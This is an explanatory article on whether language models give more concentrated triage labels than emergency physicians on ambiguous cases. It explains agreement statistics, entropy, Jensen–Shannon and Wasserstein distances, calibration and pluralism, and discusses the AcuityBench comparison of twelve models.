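# Over-certainty of language models compared with physicians on ambiguous triage cases

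## Triage levels and why physicians disagree about them

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and where they should get it. Nurses do it in emergency departments, ambulance services do it over the telephone, and people at home do it when they decide whether a pain can wait. Many of them now ask a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT that generates text word by word. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites OpenAI figures that more than 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT for health questions by early 2026.

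Physicians who read the same description of a patient often disagree about how urgent the case is, while a language model asked the same question several times usually gives the same answer. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models available in April 2026 on 217 cases that had split a panel of emergency physicians, and found that the models' answers were generally more concentrated than the physicians'. Whether that is a defect depends a good deal on why the physicians disagreed.

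### What an acuity level commits people to

*Emergency Triage* (Marsden, Newton and colleagues, 2016) describes triage as clinical risk management for times when need exceeds capacity. The nurse assigns each patient an acuity level, an urgency category that determines what happens next. The nurse does not try to make a diagnosis because there is too little time. Diagnosis would also be a poor guide to urgency, since people with the same condition, such as a sprained ankle, can arrive in severe pain or in none.

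A triage level means different things in different systems. In the Manchester system, each of five levels sets a maximum time to first contact with the treating clinician: 0, 10, 60, 120 or 240 minutes on the British scale. The German version used in *Triage Performance Across Large Language Models, ChatGPT, and Untrained Doctors* (Masanneck, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) allows 0, 10, 30, 90 and 120 minutes. The Emergency Severity Index, which 94% of US emergency departments use according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), also has five levels but sets no maximum waiting times. The nurse asks whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention, then whether the presentation is high-risk. For stable patients, the nurse predicts how many resources they will need before they can go home or to a ward, and checks for dangerous vital signs, so level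 3 mostly reflects expected resource use.

On the telephone the clinician cannot see the patient and lacks many of the usual signs, which is why Marsden and colleagues consider telephone triage inherently riskier. Their telephone version has fewer outcomes: see someone face to face now, soon or later, or look after yourself. The scale in AcuityBench is close to that. Linzmayer and colleagues took it from a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues:

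- A: stay at home and keep an eye on the problem
- B: get a routine appointment in the next few weeks
- C: get an urgent outpatient appointment within 24–48 hours
- D: leave for the emergency department at once

Hospital scales rank people who have already arrived, while the A to D scale is used to decide whether they should come at all. It also involves more than timing. Under the instructions, physicians choosing between C and D had to judge whether an outpatient workup could deal with the problem or whether the patient needed the tests, monitoring and immediate treatment of an emergency department. Two physicians could therefore agree about the illness but disagree about what a clinic can manage in two days. A physician who found two neighbouring levels equally defensible could use a boundary label (A|B, B|C or C|D).

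Over-triage means giving a case a more urgent level than the reference label, and under-triage means giving it a less urgent one. Under-triage can delay care for something serious, while over-triage crowds emergency departments. Because both terms depend on a reference label, it is unclear whether an answer of C is an error when experts are divided between C and D.

### How far trained raters agree

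The usual measure of agreement between two raters is kappa, their agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means identical ratings. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of raters.

*Accuracy and Reliability of Emergency Department Triage Using the Emergency Severity Index* (Mistry, Stewart De Ramirez and colleagues, 2018) tested 87 trained nurses in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States on standard written scenarios. The nurses matched the official answer key 59.2% of the time, and their agreement with one another, measured by alpha, was 0.730. Overall accuracy did not differ by experience or country. The nurses did best on scenarios of medium urgency (76.4% correct) and much worse on the most urgent (44.1%) and the least urgent (54%). Under-triage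 was about twice as common as over-triage (27.6% against 13.2%), according to JournalFeed's *ESI*, a digest of the study for clinicians.

Other studies support this. Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Triage Performance in Emergency Medicine*, reviewed research on five widely used scales and found that only 11 of 42 reported kappas exceeded 0.8. But much of the older evidence is weak. Farrohknia, Castrén and colleagues (2011), in *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*, based their conclusions on ten reliability studies and rated nine of them low quality, mainly because they doubted whether the results would hold for other nurses and patients.

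One of the better figures comes from Düsseldorf, where Masanneck and colleagues turned 124 real emergency cases into written vignettes and had two experienced Manchester instructors rate them independently. Their quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.82. This measure penalises a disagreement by the square of its distance, so a two-level gap counts four times as much as a one-level gap. This favours raters who mostly differ by one level, and de Souza, Chianca and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability analysis of the Manchester Triage System*, warn that weighted kappas overestimate reliability. Four doctors who worked in the Düsseldorf department without Manchester training averaged 0.68 against the instructors' agreed answers.

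Agreement on real patients appears similar. In *Comparison of Reliability and Validity of the Chinese Four-Level and Three-District Triage*, two groups of nurses assessed 254 patients and reached a kappa of 0.731 on the Australasian scale and 0.686 on the Chinese one. In *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) compared the levels Korean nurses assigned to 50 patients with a consensus of emergency physicians and found a kappa of 0.793. The nurses disagreed with the physicians on four patients and under-triaged all of them. The sample included only patients in the three least urgent of Korea's five levels.

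A harsher test compares the triage level with what the patient turned out to need. Hinson and colleagues found that between 3% and 45% of patients admitted to hospital had received one of the two lowest levels at triage. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) applied rules for determining the correct level to the electronic records of 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in one Californian health system. They estimated that triage assigned the wrong level in about a third of visits and identified only 66% of critically ill patients.

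Agreement scores for trained people using a protocol tend to be around 0.7 or 0.8. The AcuityBench physicians had only the four definitions and a page of instructions, and many of their cases were forum posts and chat messages. Across the 667 cases they rated, alpha was 0.545, even though the calculation counted a boundary label as agreeing with either of its two levels. Forum posts and chat messages would probably lower agreement among any raters.

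### Three sources of disagreement

In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman writes on a Thursday evening that her left calf has ached since a long flight on Tuesday, and asks whether she should see somebody. She may have a blood clot, which could travel to her lungs. Of five emergency physicians who read the message, three answer C and two answer D.

Physicians may disagree because a fact is missing. The patient has not said whether her calf is swollen or whether she is short of breath. One physician assumes the reassuring answer and another assumes the alarming one, and asking her a single question might lead them to agree.

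Or they may differ in how much risk they accept. Suppose she replies that the calf is slightly swollen and her breathing is normal, and two physicians both put the chance of a clot at one in ten. One would accept a scan tomorrow, while the other wants it done today. More information about her symptoms would not settle their disagreement.

Individual physicians are also inconsistent. A physician who answers C to a message might have answered D to the same message at the end of a night shift.

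There is some evidence for each of these, but none from quite this kind of decision. Borgohain and Mariathas examined the effect of missing facts using HealthBench, a set of health conversations in which physicians judged whether a model's reply met given criteria. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The rate was only 13.4% where the uncertainty was purely medical, meaning that no further question would resolve it. This result may not carry over to triage, because two physicians can agree that a reply handles an open medical question well and still disagree about whether to send the patient to hospital that night. The effect of missing context is also modest overall, since these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

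The best evidence for differing thresholds concerns hospital admission. In *Variation in Emergency Department Physician Admitting Practices and Subsequent Mortality*, Coussens and Ly (2024) compared 2,098 physicians across 105 emergency departments for US veterans. Within the same department, a physician at the 10th percentile admitted 32.6% of patients with chest pain and one at the 90th percentile admitted 56.6%, after adjustment for factors such as arrival time, age and triage level. Physicians who admitted more patients with chest pain also tended to admit more with shortness of breath (a correlation of 0.73), which suggests a stable habit. Patients of physicians who admitted more were no less likely to die. For chest pain, differences between physicians explained 9.3% of the variation in admissions, about twice as much as triage level did. However, Coussens and Ly point out that these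 differences may not reflect different risk thresholds, because physicians who admit fewer patients may be better at telling serious cases from harmless ones or more comfortable with uncertainty. Their data cannot separate these explanations.

Measuring a person's inconsistency requires asking them the same question twice, which few studies do. De Souza and colleagues had 361 Brazilian nurses assign Manchester levels to 28 written cases, and 153 of them later repeated the cases without seeing their earlier answers. These nurses agreed with their own first ratings (kappa 0.70) about as well as the full group agreed with the answer key (0.69). The cases were unusually clear because three specialists had approved the clues in each one, and the Manchester flow charts leave little room for personal thresholds. Much of the remaining disagreement was presumably noise, along with some misreading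 of the charts.

The woman with the sore calf can learn something useful when physicians disagree because of a missing fact or a difference in thresholds. If they split because they do not know whether she is breathless, somebody should ask her. If they split over a one-in-ten risk, she learns that competent doctors would accept different risks on her behalf, and she may have a view of her own, particularly if the nearest hospital is two hours away. Inconsistent ratings reflect how a physician's judgment varies from day to day, so she learns nothing about her own case from them. Averaging over more ratings removes this variation, and reproducing it would not make a model more useful.

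A split of three C ratings and two D ratings looks the same whichever source of disagreement produced it. Telling the sources apart would take repeat ratings, or a second round after the physicians received the missing facts. AcuityBench has five physicians' ratings per case and no repeats, so its physician distributions (the share of the panel's votes on each level) mix all three sources.

### How a model produces a label, and where its certainty shows

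A language model produces an acuity label the same way it produces any other text. It scores each possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the prompt asks for a single letter, the label is the letter drawn.

Temperature is the setting that controls how random the choice of word is. The software divides every score by the temperature *T* before converting the scores to probabilities, so a word with score *s* gets a probability proportional to exp(*s*/*T*). Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives C a probability of 70% and D 30%. At 0.5 the same scores give about 84% and 16%, and at 2 about 60% and 40%. At 0 the software always takes the most likely word, so C comes out essentially every time and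 the output no longer shows that D had a 30% probability.

Researchers choose the temperature to suit their purpose. Lee and colleagues set it to 0 to get reproducible answers, and left OpenAI's o3 out of their main comparison because its temperature is fixed at 1. Linzmayer and colleagues asked each model about each case five times at a temperature of 1 to see how much its answers varied.

A model's certainty can be measured in three ways. One is to look at its word probabilities, the 70% and 30% above, if the company running the model discloses them. These can mislead when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. By the time the model reaches the label, that reasoning may have made one letter almost inevitable, so the letter's probability will be close to 100% even if another run would have reached a different one.

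Repeated answers avoid that problem because each run starts afresh. The share of answers at each level forms the model distribution, which is the measure AcuityBench uses. This distribution depends on the temperature, and a model that answers consistently can still perform poorly. When Masanneck and colleagues gave their 124 vignettes to several models four times each, Mixtral 8x7b produced the same results in all four rounds but had the lowest agreement with the instructors of any model tested, with a kappa of 0.42.

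The last is stated confidence. When asked how sure it is, the model may write "90%". It generates that figure as text, just as it generates the label, and the figure need not match either the word probabilities or the count over repeated runs.

Five runs of one model resemble one physician rating the same case five times, and a physician who gave the same level every time would be praised for consistency. A panel's ratings vary because its members make different assumptions about the missing facts and use different thresholds. Calling a model over-certain because its answers cover fewer levels than the panel's therefore assumes that its output should represent the range of expert opinion, which no one expects of a single physician.

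## How the spread of judgements is measured and compared

In an invented case, a 34-year-old man writes that he fainted for a few seconds in a hot kitchen this morning and now feels well. Five emergency physicians read the message and vote A|B, B, C, C and D. A model answers C four times and D once. The model looks more certain than the panel. Some measures of this difference show how concentrated each set of answers is. Others show how far apart the two sets are, and a model can score badly on those without being over-certain.

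### From votes to shares

Linzmayer and colleagues give each physician one vote and split a boundary label equally between its two levels. The share of a level in the physician distribution is then

*q*(level) = (votes for that level alone + ½ × boundary votes that include it) ÷ number of physicians

The A|B vote counts as half a vote for A and half for B, so A has 0.5 votes out of five, B has 1.5, C has 2 and D has 1. In the model distribution, each level's share is the number of model answers that chose it, divided by five.

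| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Model | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average of the two | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Physicians, running total | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Model, running total | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

AcuityBench's physicians could choose from seven labels, including combined ones such as C|D, while the models were prompted to assign "the single best acuity label" out of four. If five physicians all vote C|D, they agree completely, but their distribution is half C and half D. A model cannot mark both levels as defensible, so if it picks C every time, it will look more concentrated than the physicians. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from the difference in available labels.

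### How concentrated the answers are

Entropy is a number for how spread out a distribution is:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The sum runs over the levels, and a level with no votes adds nothing. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits. For four levels, it ranges from 0 bits, when every answer is the same, to 2 bits, when each level gets a quarter of the answers. The physicians' entropy is 1.85 bits and the model's is 0.72. These figures are easier to interpret as the number of equally popular levels that would give the same entropy, which is 2 raised to the power of the entropy. This number is 3.6 for the physicians and 1.6 for the model.

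Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, subtract the human entropy from the model's and use the difference as a score, which here is about −1.1 bits. Entropy does not depend on which levels the answers fall on, so a model that told the man to stay at home four times and to book a routine appointment once would also have an entropy of 0.72 bits.

The majority-consensus rate is the share of cases in which more than half of the answers fall on one level. It is a cruder measure because it treats three matching answers out of five the same as five out of five. The man's case counts towards the model's rate, since the model put 80% of its answers on C, but not towards the physicians' rate, since their largest share on any level is 40%.

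The rate also depends on the number of answers, because small samples can produce a majority by chance. If a model drew each answer at random in exactly the physicians' proportions, in which no level has a majority, a set of five answers would contain a majority 55% of the time and a set of fifteen would contain one 27% of the time.

### Disagreement within the panel

To decide which cases are ambiguous, Linzmayer and colleagues compare the physicians' labels pair by pair. They number the levels 1 to 4 and take the squared gap between the nearest levels of the two labels, which they call the set-overlap distance:

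*d*(*a*, *b*) = min (*x* − *y*)², for any level *x* in label *a* and any level *y* in label *b*

A|B and B share a level, so the distance between them is 0. A|B and C are one level apart at their nearest, which gives a distance of 1, and A|B and D are two levels apart, which gives a distance of 4. The five votes on the fainting man make ten pairs, whose distances add up to 14, so the mean is 1.4. AcuityBench treats a case as ambiguous when the mean is above 0.75.

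That threshold excludes a lot of ordinary disagreement, because a panel of three to five physicians split between two neighbouring levels cannot reach 0.75. The physicians who judged the woman with the sore calf split three to two between C and D, which gives a mean distance of 0.6. AcuityBench would have classified her case as a consensus case with C as the reference label, and counted a model's answer of D as over-triage. Every ambiguous case therefore includes at least two physicians whose labels are two or more levels apart, so results on these cases may not carry over to the more common disagreements between neighbouring levels.

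Krippendorff's alpha uses the same distance to summarise agreement over a whole collection of cases:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ ÷ *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the average distance between two ratings of the same case, and *D*ₑ is the average distance between any two ratings in the whole collection, regardless of case. If those averages were 1.4 and 2, alpha would be 0.3. For the 217 ambiguous cases it was 0.041, so two physicians rating the same patient differed almost as much, on average, as two physicians rating different patients. Much of that is because Linzmayer and colleagues chose these cases because physicians disagreed about them.

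### How far the model is from the panel

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares two distributions by measuring how far each lies from their average. With *p* for the model's shares, *q* for the physicians' and *m* for the average of the two,

JSD = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)

Comparing each distribution with the average of the two avoids the division by zero that a direct comparison would involve at A and B, which the model never chose. The model's sum is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.230; D adds nothing because its share is the same in both distributions and so in their average. The physicians' sum is 0.1 × ln 2 + 0.3 × ln 2 + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.115. Half of the two sums' total is 0.173, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 0.693 for distributions with no level in common.

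Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask researchers to state which logarithm they used and whether they report the divergence or its square root. Both choices change the result considerably. The same comparison gives a divergence of 0.173 with natural logarithms and 0.249 with base 2, and the square roots are 0.415 and 0.499. AcuityBench uses natural logarithms and does not take the square root.

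JSD ignores the order of the levels. If a whole panel votes D, a model that always answers C and a model that always answers A both score 0.693, although one sends the patient to a clinic within two days and the other leaves an emergency at home. Wasserstein-1 distance (W-1) does respect the order. It adds up the gaps between the two running totals at A, B and C:

W-1 = |*P*(A) − *Q*(A)| + |*P*(B) − *Q*(B)| + |*P*(C) − *Q*(C)|

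For the fainting man this is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.5. The result is the average number of levels votes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here, a tenth of the votes move up two levels from A to C, and three tenths move up one level from B to C. The scale runs from 0 to 3. Against the unanimous D panel, the model that always answers C scores 1 and the model that always answers A scores 3.

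Neither distance measures concentration. Suppose another panel votes A, B, B, C and C, and a model answers B, C, C, D and D. The model's answers are one level too urgent but exactly as spread out as the physicians' votes, with an entropy of 1.52 bits for both. Its W-1 is 1.0 and its JSD is 0.225, both worse than the over-certain model's scores. A large distance can mean over-certainty, a shift towards urgency or a mixture, and entropy or the majority-consensus rate is needed to tell which.

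Another useful measure is whether a model's answers vary more on the cases that divide people. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan et al., 2025) measures this for yes-or-no questions by correlating the variance of the model's answers with the variance of the human ones. It reports this correlation alongside distributional alignment because the two measures can give different results. If 20% of people say yes and a model says yes 80% of the time, the variances are identical but the answers are nearly opposite. Conversely, a model could be over-certain on every case and still vary slightly more on the contested ones. Its answers would then reproduce a panel's spread poorly, but their variance would flag contested cases fairly well.

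### What five votes and five answers cannot show

A small sample tends to look more concentrated than its source because it often misses rare answers. A model that answers D one time in ten will give no D in five runs 59% of the time. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that entropy computed from observed shares is too low on average, by roughly (*K* − 1)/2*N* natural-log units for *K* possible answers and *N* observations. With four levels and five observations, that is 0.43 bits. The exact shortfall is a little larger for the fainting man's case, where five answers drawn in the physicians' proportions have an average entropy of 1.34 bits, about half a bit below the true 1.85.

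*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) reports the same shortfall in five small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The questions in that study allowed many different answers, so more could be missed than with four triage levels.

Corrections exist, but they work poorly on samples this small. The Miller–Madow correction uses the number of different answers observed to estimate the expected shortfall, then adds it back. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) considers it for five samples, where it adds 0.14 bits if two different answers appeared. That would raise the example model from 0.72 to 0.87 bits. Applied to the physicians, who used all four levels, it would give 2.28 bits, which exceeds the 2-bit maximum for four levels. It would add nothing if all five answers were the same, which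 is when an unobserved second answer matters most. More elaborate methods do better, but McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, note that no entropy estimator is free of bias in general.

The physicians' votes are a sample too. Suppose two panels of five vote independently, each physician choosing a single level with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. The average distance between two such panels is a JSD of 0.18 and a W-1 of 0.56. The over-certain model scored 0.173 and 0.5, so it is about as close to the first panel as a second panel would be. Averaging over hundreds of cases makes the estimate steadier but does not remove this floor. (AcuityBench's twelve models averaged between 0.245 and 0.327 on JSD, which is above the floor in this example, though the floor varies from case to case.)

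Entropy better separates the physicians' votes from the model's answers, but one case is not decisive. Five votes drawn in the physicians' proportions would be as concentrated as the model's answers, either four to one or unanimous, about one time in eight. This would be unlikely to happen by chance on most of 217 cases.

Baan and colleagues show how to measure the floor when there are enough votes. They used sentence pairs for which 100 people had each judged whether one sentence followed from the other. For each pair, they drew 20 of the 100 votes, treated the share for each answer as an ideal model's prediction, and scored it against all 100. Two ideal models made this way had almost the same pattern of errors, and a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, an older language model, was far worse than either. AcuityBench has only five votes per case, too few for this method, and Linzmayer and colleagues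 caution that the distances they report partly reflect sampling variability.

Selecting cases for disagreement inflates the measured spread of physicians' judgements, which is the opposite of the bias in entropy. A case entered the ambiguous set because five particular physicians disagreed widely about it, and in some cases they will have done so by chance, so a second panel would probably be less divided on average. More votes are needed to tell which bias is larger.

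### Matching the panel and being right

Distributional alignment is easy to confuse with calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b/*N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where *n*_b is the number of predictions in band *b* and *N* is the total. A model that is 90% confident in each of 100 answers should get 90 of them right.

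To score an answer as right, researchers need one correct label, and they usually take the most popular human one. Baan and colleagues point out that when people disagree, this can make a model that copies the human votes perfectly look badly calibrated. Such a model would give C a probability of 40% in the fainting man's case. C is the panel's most popular label, so the model's top choice would count as right, as it would on every other case. The model would be 100% accurate with a confidence of 40%. On the sentence pairs, a perfect copy of the human votes had a calibration error of 0.25, while RoBERTa, which was right only 74% of the time, had an error of 0.14. Rescaling RoBERTa's probabilities cut its error to 0.03 but moved them only slightly closer to the human votes, with the average distance falling from 0.26 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

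A model therefore cannot in general satisfy both standards with one set of probabilities. When a model spreads its probability evenly over all the answers, it may mean that every answer is plausible or that the model cannot handle the question. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the probabilities to represent human variation and building a separate mechanism to predict errors. The distinction matters in triage because a patient whose case divides experts may want to hear about the options, while a patient whose case the model handles badly needs a different adviser.

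### One adviser or a whole panel

Whether a model should match the panel's spread is a separate dispute. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as the people it is meant to represent. For the fainting man, such a model would answer A 10% of the time, B 30%, C 40% and D 20%.

The best argument for wanting a model's answers to split where physicians split is that disagreement contains information. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that people who label the same item differently are often giving their best judgement on something with several plausible answers, and that a majority vote throws this information away. The loss is more serious when one model advises millions of people. A physician who always chooses C in an ambiguous case affects only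 her own patients, and other patients may see a physician who chooses D. If the model always answers C, the minority view disappears from practice, and if C is wrong for some group of patients, it is wrong for all of them at once. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, raise a similar worry about models that apply one set of medical values to everybody. A model whose answers split where physicians split would also help hospitals find contested cases, because they could ask it about the same case several times.

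The argument against having the model match the panel's spread of answers concerns the person asking. The fainting man asks once and gets one answer. If the model matches the panel, there is a one in ten chance that it tells him to stay at home and a one in five chance that it sends him to the emergency department, and nothing about his condition determines which answer he gets. He does not learn that experts differ. If he asks again in the evening, he may get different advice for the same symptoms, and he would be right to trust the model less, as he would a physician who wavered. Wu and Bodhwani draw a related distinction between learning what people believe and deciding how a system should act on it.

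Sorensen and colleagues are closer to this second view than the use of their definition suggests. They want distributional pluralism mainly for models that simulate populations, for instance to pilot a survey, and they say randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour "needs to be tightly controlled". For advice, they suggest that a single reply should set out all the reasonable answers, which they call Overton pluralism. They warn that this can create false balance unless the reply shows how much support each answer has. A reply to the fainting man could recommend an appointment within two days, add that some physicians would send him in now, and ask whether he has a heart condition or fainted without warning.

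The comparison also depends on which physicians make up the panel. AcuityBench's votes came from 20 emergency physicians, 17 of whom worked in urban emergency departments. Linzmayer and colleagues expect that physicians in other specialties might set the thresholds between urgency levels differently, especially for less urgent complaints. A model that matched this panel's spread of judgements exactly would therefore reproduce the habits of a fairly narrow group.

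For a single piece of advice, the case for a model giving consistent answers seems stronger than the case for varying them. Those who favour variation are right that disagreement among physicians is worth knowing about, but giving a patient one randomly drawn answer is a poor way to convey it.

### A steady answer from an uncertain adviser

A model that gives the same label every time may still be very unsure which level is right, because the label is a decision and the two possible mistakes have different costs. Treat the fainting man's shares as an adviser's probabilities that each level is the correct one. Let under-triage cost 5 for each level and over-triage cost 1. The expected costs of answering C and D are

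C: 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.5

D: 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.3

Answering B would carry a penalty of 4.1, and answering A would carry a penalty of 8.5. D is the best answer, although the adviser gives it a probability of only 0.2 and thinks C is twice as likely. An adviser who reasons this way will answer D five times out of five, so the answers have an entropy of zero even though the adviser's beliefs have an entropy of 1.85 bits.

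With costs of this form, the best label is the lowest one at which the running total of probability reaches *u*/(*u* + *o*), where *u* is the cost of under-triage per level and *o* is the cost of over-triage per level. Here that threshold is 5/6, or 0.83. The running total at C is only 0.80, so the best label is D. If under-triage cost 4 instead of 5, C and D would tie, and at any lower cost C would be better. A small change in the costs can therefore move all of the model's answers from one level to the next, even if the probabilities it assigns stay the same.

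This adviser, which always answers D, has a JSD of 0.42 and a W-1 of 1.3 against the panel, both far worse than the scores of the model that answered C four times. A model that drew its answers in the panel's exact proportions would approach a perfect score on both measures over many runs, but its expected loss would be 2.94, more than twice that of always answering D.

The weak point in this calculation is the first step, which reads physicians' votes as probabilities. Votes are decisions too, and each physician has presumably allowed for the danger of missing something before voting. The physician who voted D may have thought a serious cause quite unlikely. Adding a penalty for under-triage therefore probably counts that danger twice. The 5-to-1 ratio is also invented. The calculation supports only the narrower point that a concentrated set of labels is compatible with a wide spread of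 belief, in physicians as well as models. For example, five physicians who each put the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm at one in ten might all vote D.

AcuityBench's pooled model answers leaned towards higher urgency than the physicians', as consequences like these would predict, but a general habit of over-triage would produce the same pattern. To find out how much weight a model would give each urgency level, researchers have to ask for that directly. Ni and colleagues compared direct questions with repeated sampling on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies, using open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters such as Llama 3.3 70B. In one version, the model stated what proportion of people would say yes. In the other, it gave the most likely human label ten times, and the researchers counted the answers. On items that had divided people, the stated proportions came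 closer to the human ones in 98.3% of the comparisons. The repeated answers were usually better at predicting the majority label. None of the tasks was medical, but at least in these models, repeated sampling missed much of what they could report about disagreement when asked.

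## Models and physicians compared on the same ambiguous cases

AcuityBench gave emergency physicians and language models the same written cases and nearly the same instructions. Linzmayer and colleagues told both groups what tests and treatment each level of care offers, and to answer as if a stranger had asked for advice. The largest difference was that the physicians could choose from seven labels and the models from four.

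### The cases and the panel

The 914 cases come from five public collections. Most are health conversations from HealthBench (369) or patients' posts on Reddit (362). The rest are 60 patient-portal messages with extracts from health records, 78 vignettes from Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health, and 45 vignettes that Semigran and colleagues used in a 2015 audit of online symptom checkers.

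For 247 of these cases, Linzmayer and colleagues could translate existing labels directly into the A to D scale. A panel of 20 emergency physicians with a median of seven years' experience rated the other 667, with five physicians rating each case independently. A physician could also vote to remove a case that gave too little information even for a boundary label. Three such votes excluded a case, and eight cases were excluded this way. If only one or two physicians voted for removal, Linzmayer and colleagues dropped those votes and kept the case, so some cases have only three or four ratings.

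Before the rating began, 76 HealthBench cases were screened out. Eight were not in English, and the others were too vague to judge, such as one that consisted only of "infant crying 2 hours". This removed the cases with the most extreme lack of facts. Most of the panel thought they could judge each of the ambiguous cases that remained.

Of the 667 rated cases, 217 exceeded the 0.75 threshold for ambiguity. Alpha was 0.041 for these cases and 0.863 for the other 450, the consensus cases. Reddit posts supplied 133 of the ambiguous cases, HealthBench 61, portal messages 18 and the Semigran vignettes five. The panel's median label was D in 24 of the ambiguous cases and C in 57, and the medians averaged roughly midway between B and C. In many of these cases, therefore, physicians disagreed about whether the patient should watch the problem at home or be seen within two days, not about whether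 the patient might be having a heart attack.

### Twelve models, five answers each

Linzmayer and colleagues queried the twelve models on 21 and 22 April 2026 and collected five answers to each case from each model. In the table, JSD and W-1 measure how far a model's five answers are from the physicians' votes, averaged over the 217 ambiguous cases. The last two columns come from a test in which the model replaces one physician on the panel.

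| Model | JSD | W-1 | Change in alpha | Swaps that moved the panel median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.245 | 0.816 | +0.069 | 34.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.246 | 0.816 | +0.045 | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.247 | 0.857 | +0.093 | 36.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.252 | 0.957 | +0.081 | 34.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.255 | 0.884 | +0.096 | 33.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.257 | 0.854 | +0.047 | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.266 | 0.899 | +0.081 | 32.9% |
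| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.269 | 0.918 | +0.039 | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.276 | 0.882 | +0.067 | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.277 | 0.858 | +0.078 | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.321 | 0.925 | +0.001 | 36.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.327 | 0.915 | +0.008 | 36.0% |

No model matches the panel closely. Linzmayer and colleagues interpret the distances as showing that the models' answers are consistently more concentrated than the physicians' judgements. That may well be true, but the distances cannot establish it because neither one measures concentration.

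It helps to know what a completely unvarying model would score. Suppose a model always answers C and 40% of the panel's votes are on C, as with the man who fainted in his kitchen. The JSD is then

½ ln(1/0.7) + ½ [0.6 ln 2 + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7)] = 0.274

The twelve models averaged 0.270. Models that never changed their answer and usually chose a level popular with the panel would score about that, but so would models that wavered a good deal between the wrong levels.

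A model can have a low distance from the physicians on the ambiguous cases and still triage poorly. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, got only 58.4% of the clear consensus cases right and gave too low a level in 27.7% of them. Yet it has the second-lowest JSD on the ambiguous cases and ties for the lowest W-1. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate model on the clear cases, at 85.3%, but ranks seventh on JSD. A likely explanation is that the small model's answers are more erratic, which spreads them over more levels and brings them closer to a divided panel. Each model's entropy would show whether this is correct, but Linzmayer and colleagues report only the distances.

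Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B have the highest JSDs. The clear cases provide some independent evidence that these two models concentrate their answers on one level, since both gave C to most patients whatever the reference label. Always answering C raises W-1 less than JSD, because C is at most two levels from any vote, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has a higher W-1 than either model. Its low JSD and high W-1 suggest that its answers overlap fairly well with the panel's but are far from them when they differ. It also leans towards urgency. On consensus cases where the panel had settled on a boundary label, 74.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptable answers were the more urgent of the two levels, compared with 37.3% for GPT-4.1.

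### Pooling three models

To approximate a panel, Linzmayer and colleagues also pooled the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to fifteen per case. The pooled answers scored better than any single model, with a JSD of 0.191 and a W-1 of 0.738.

Some of this improvement is automatic, because on both measures an equally weighted pool of distributions can never be farther from the panel than its members are on average. The three models averaged 0.265 on JSD and 0.905 on W-1, so the pool could hardly have done worse. How far it falls below the average depends on how much the models differ from one another, and pooling three identical models would bring no improvement.

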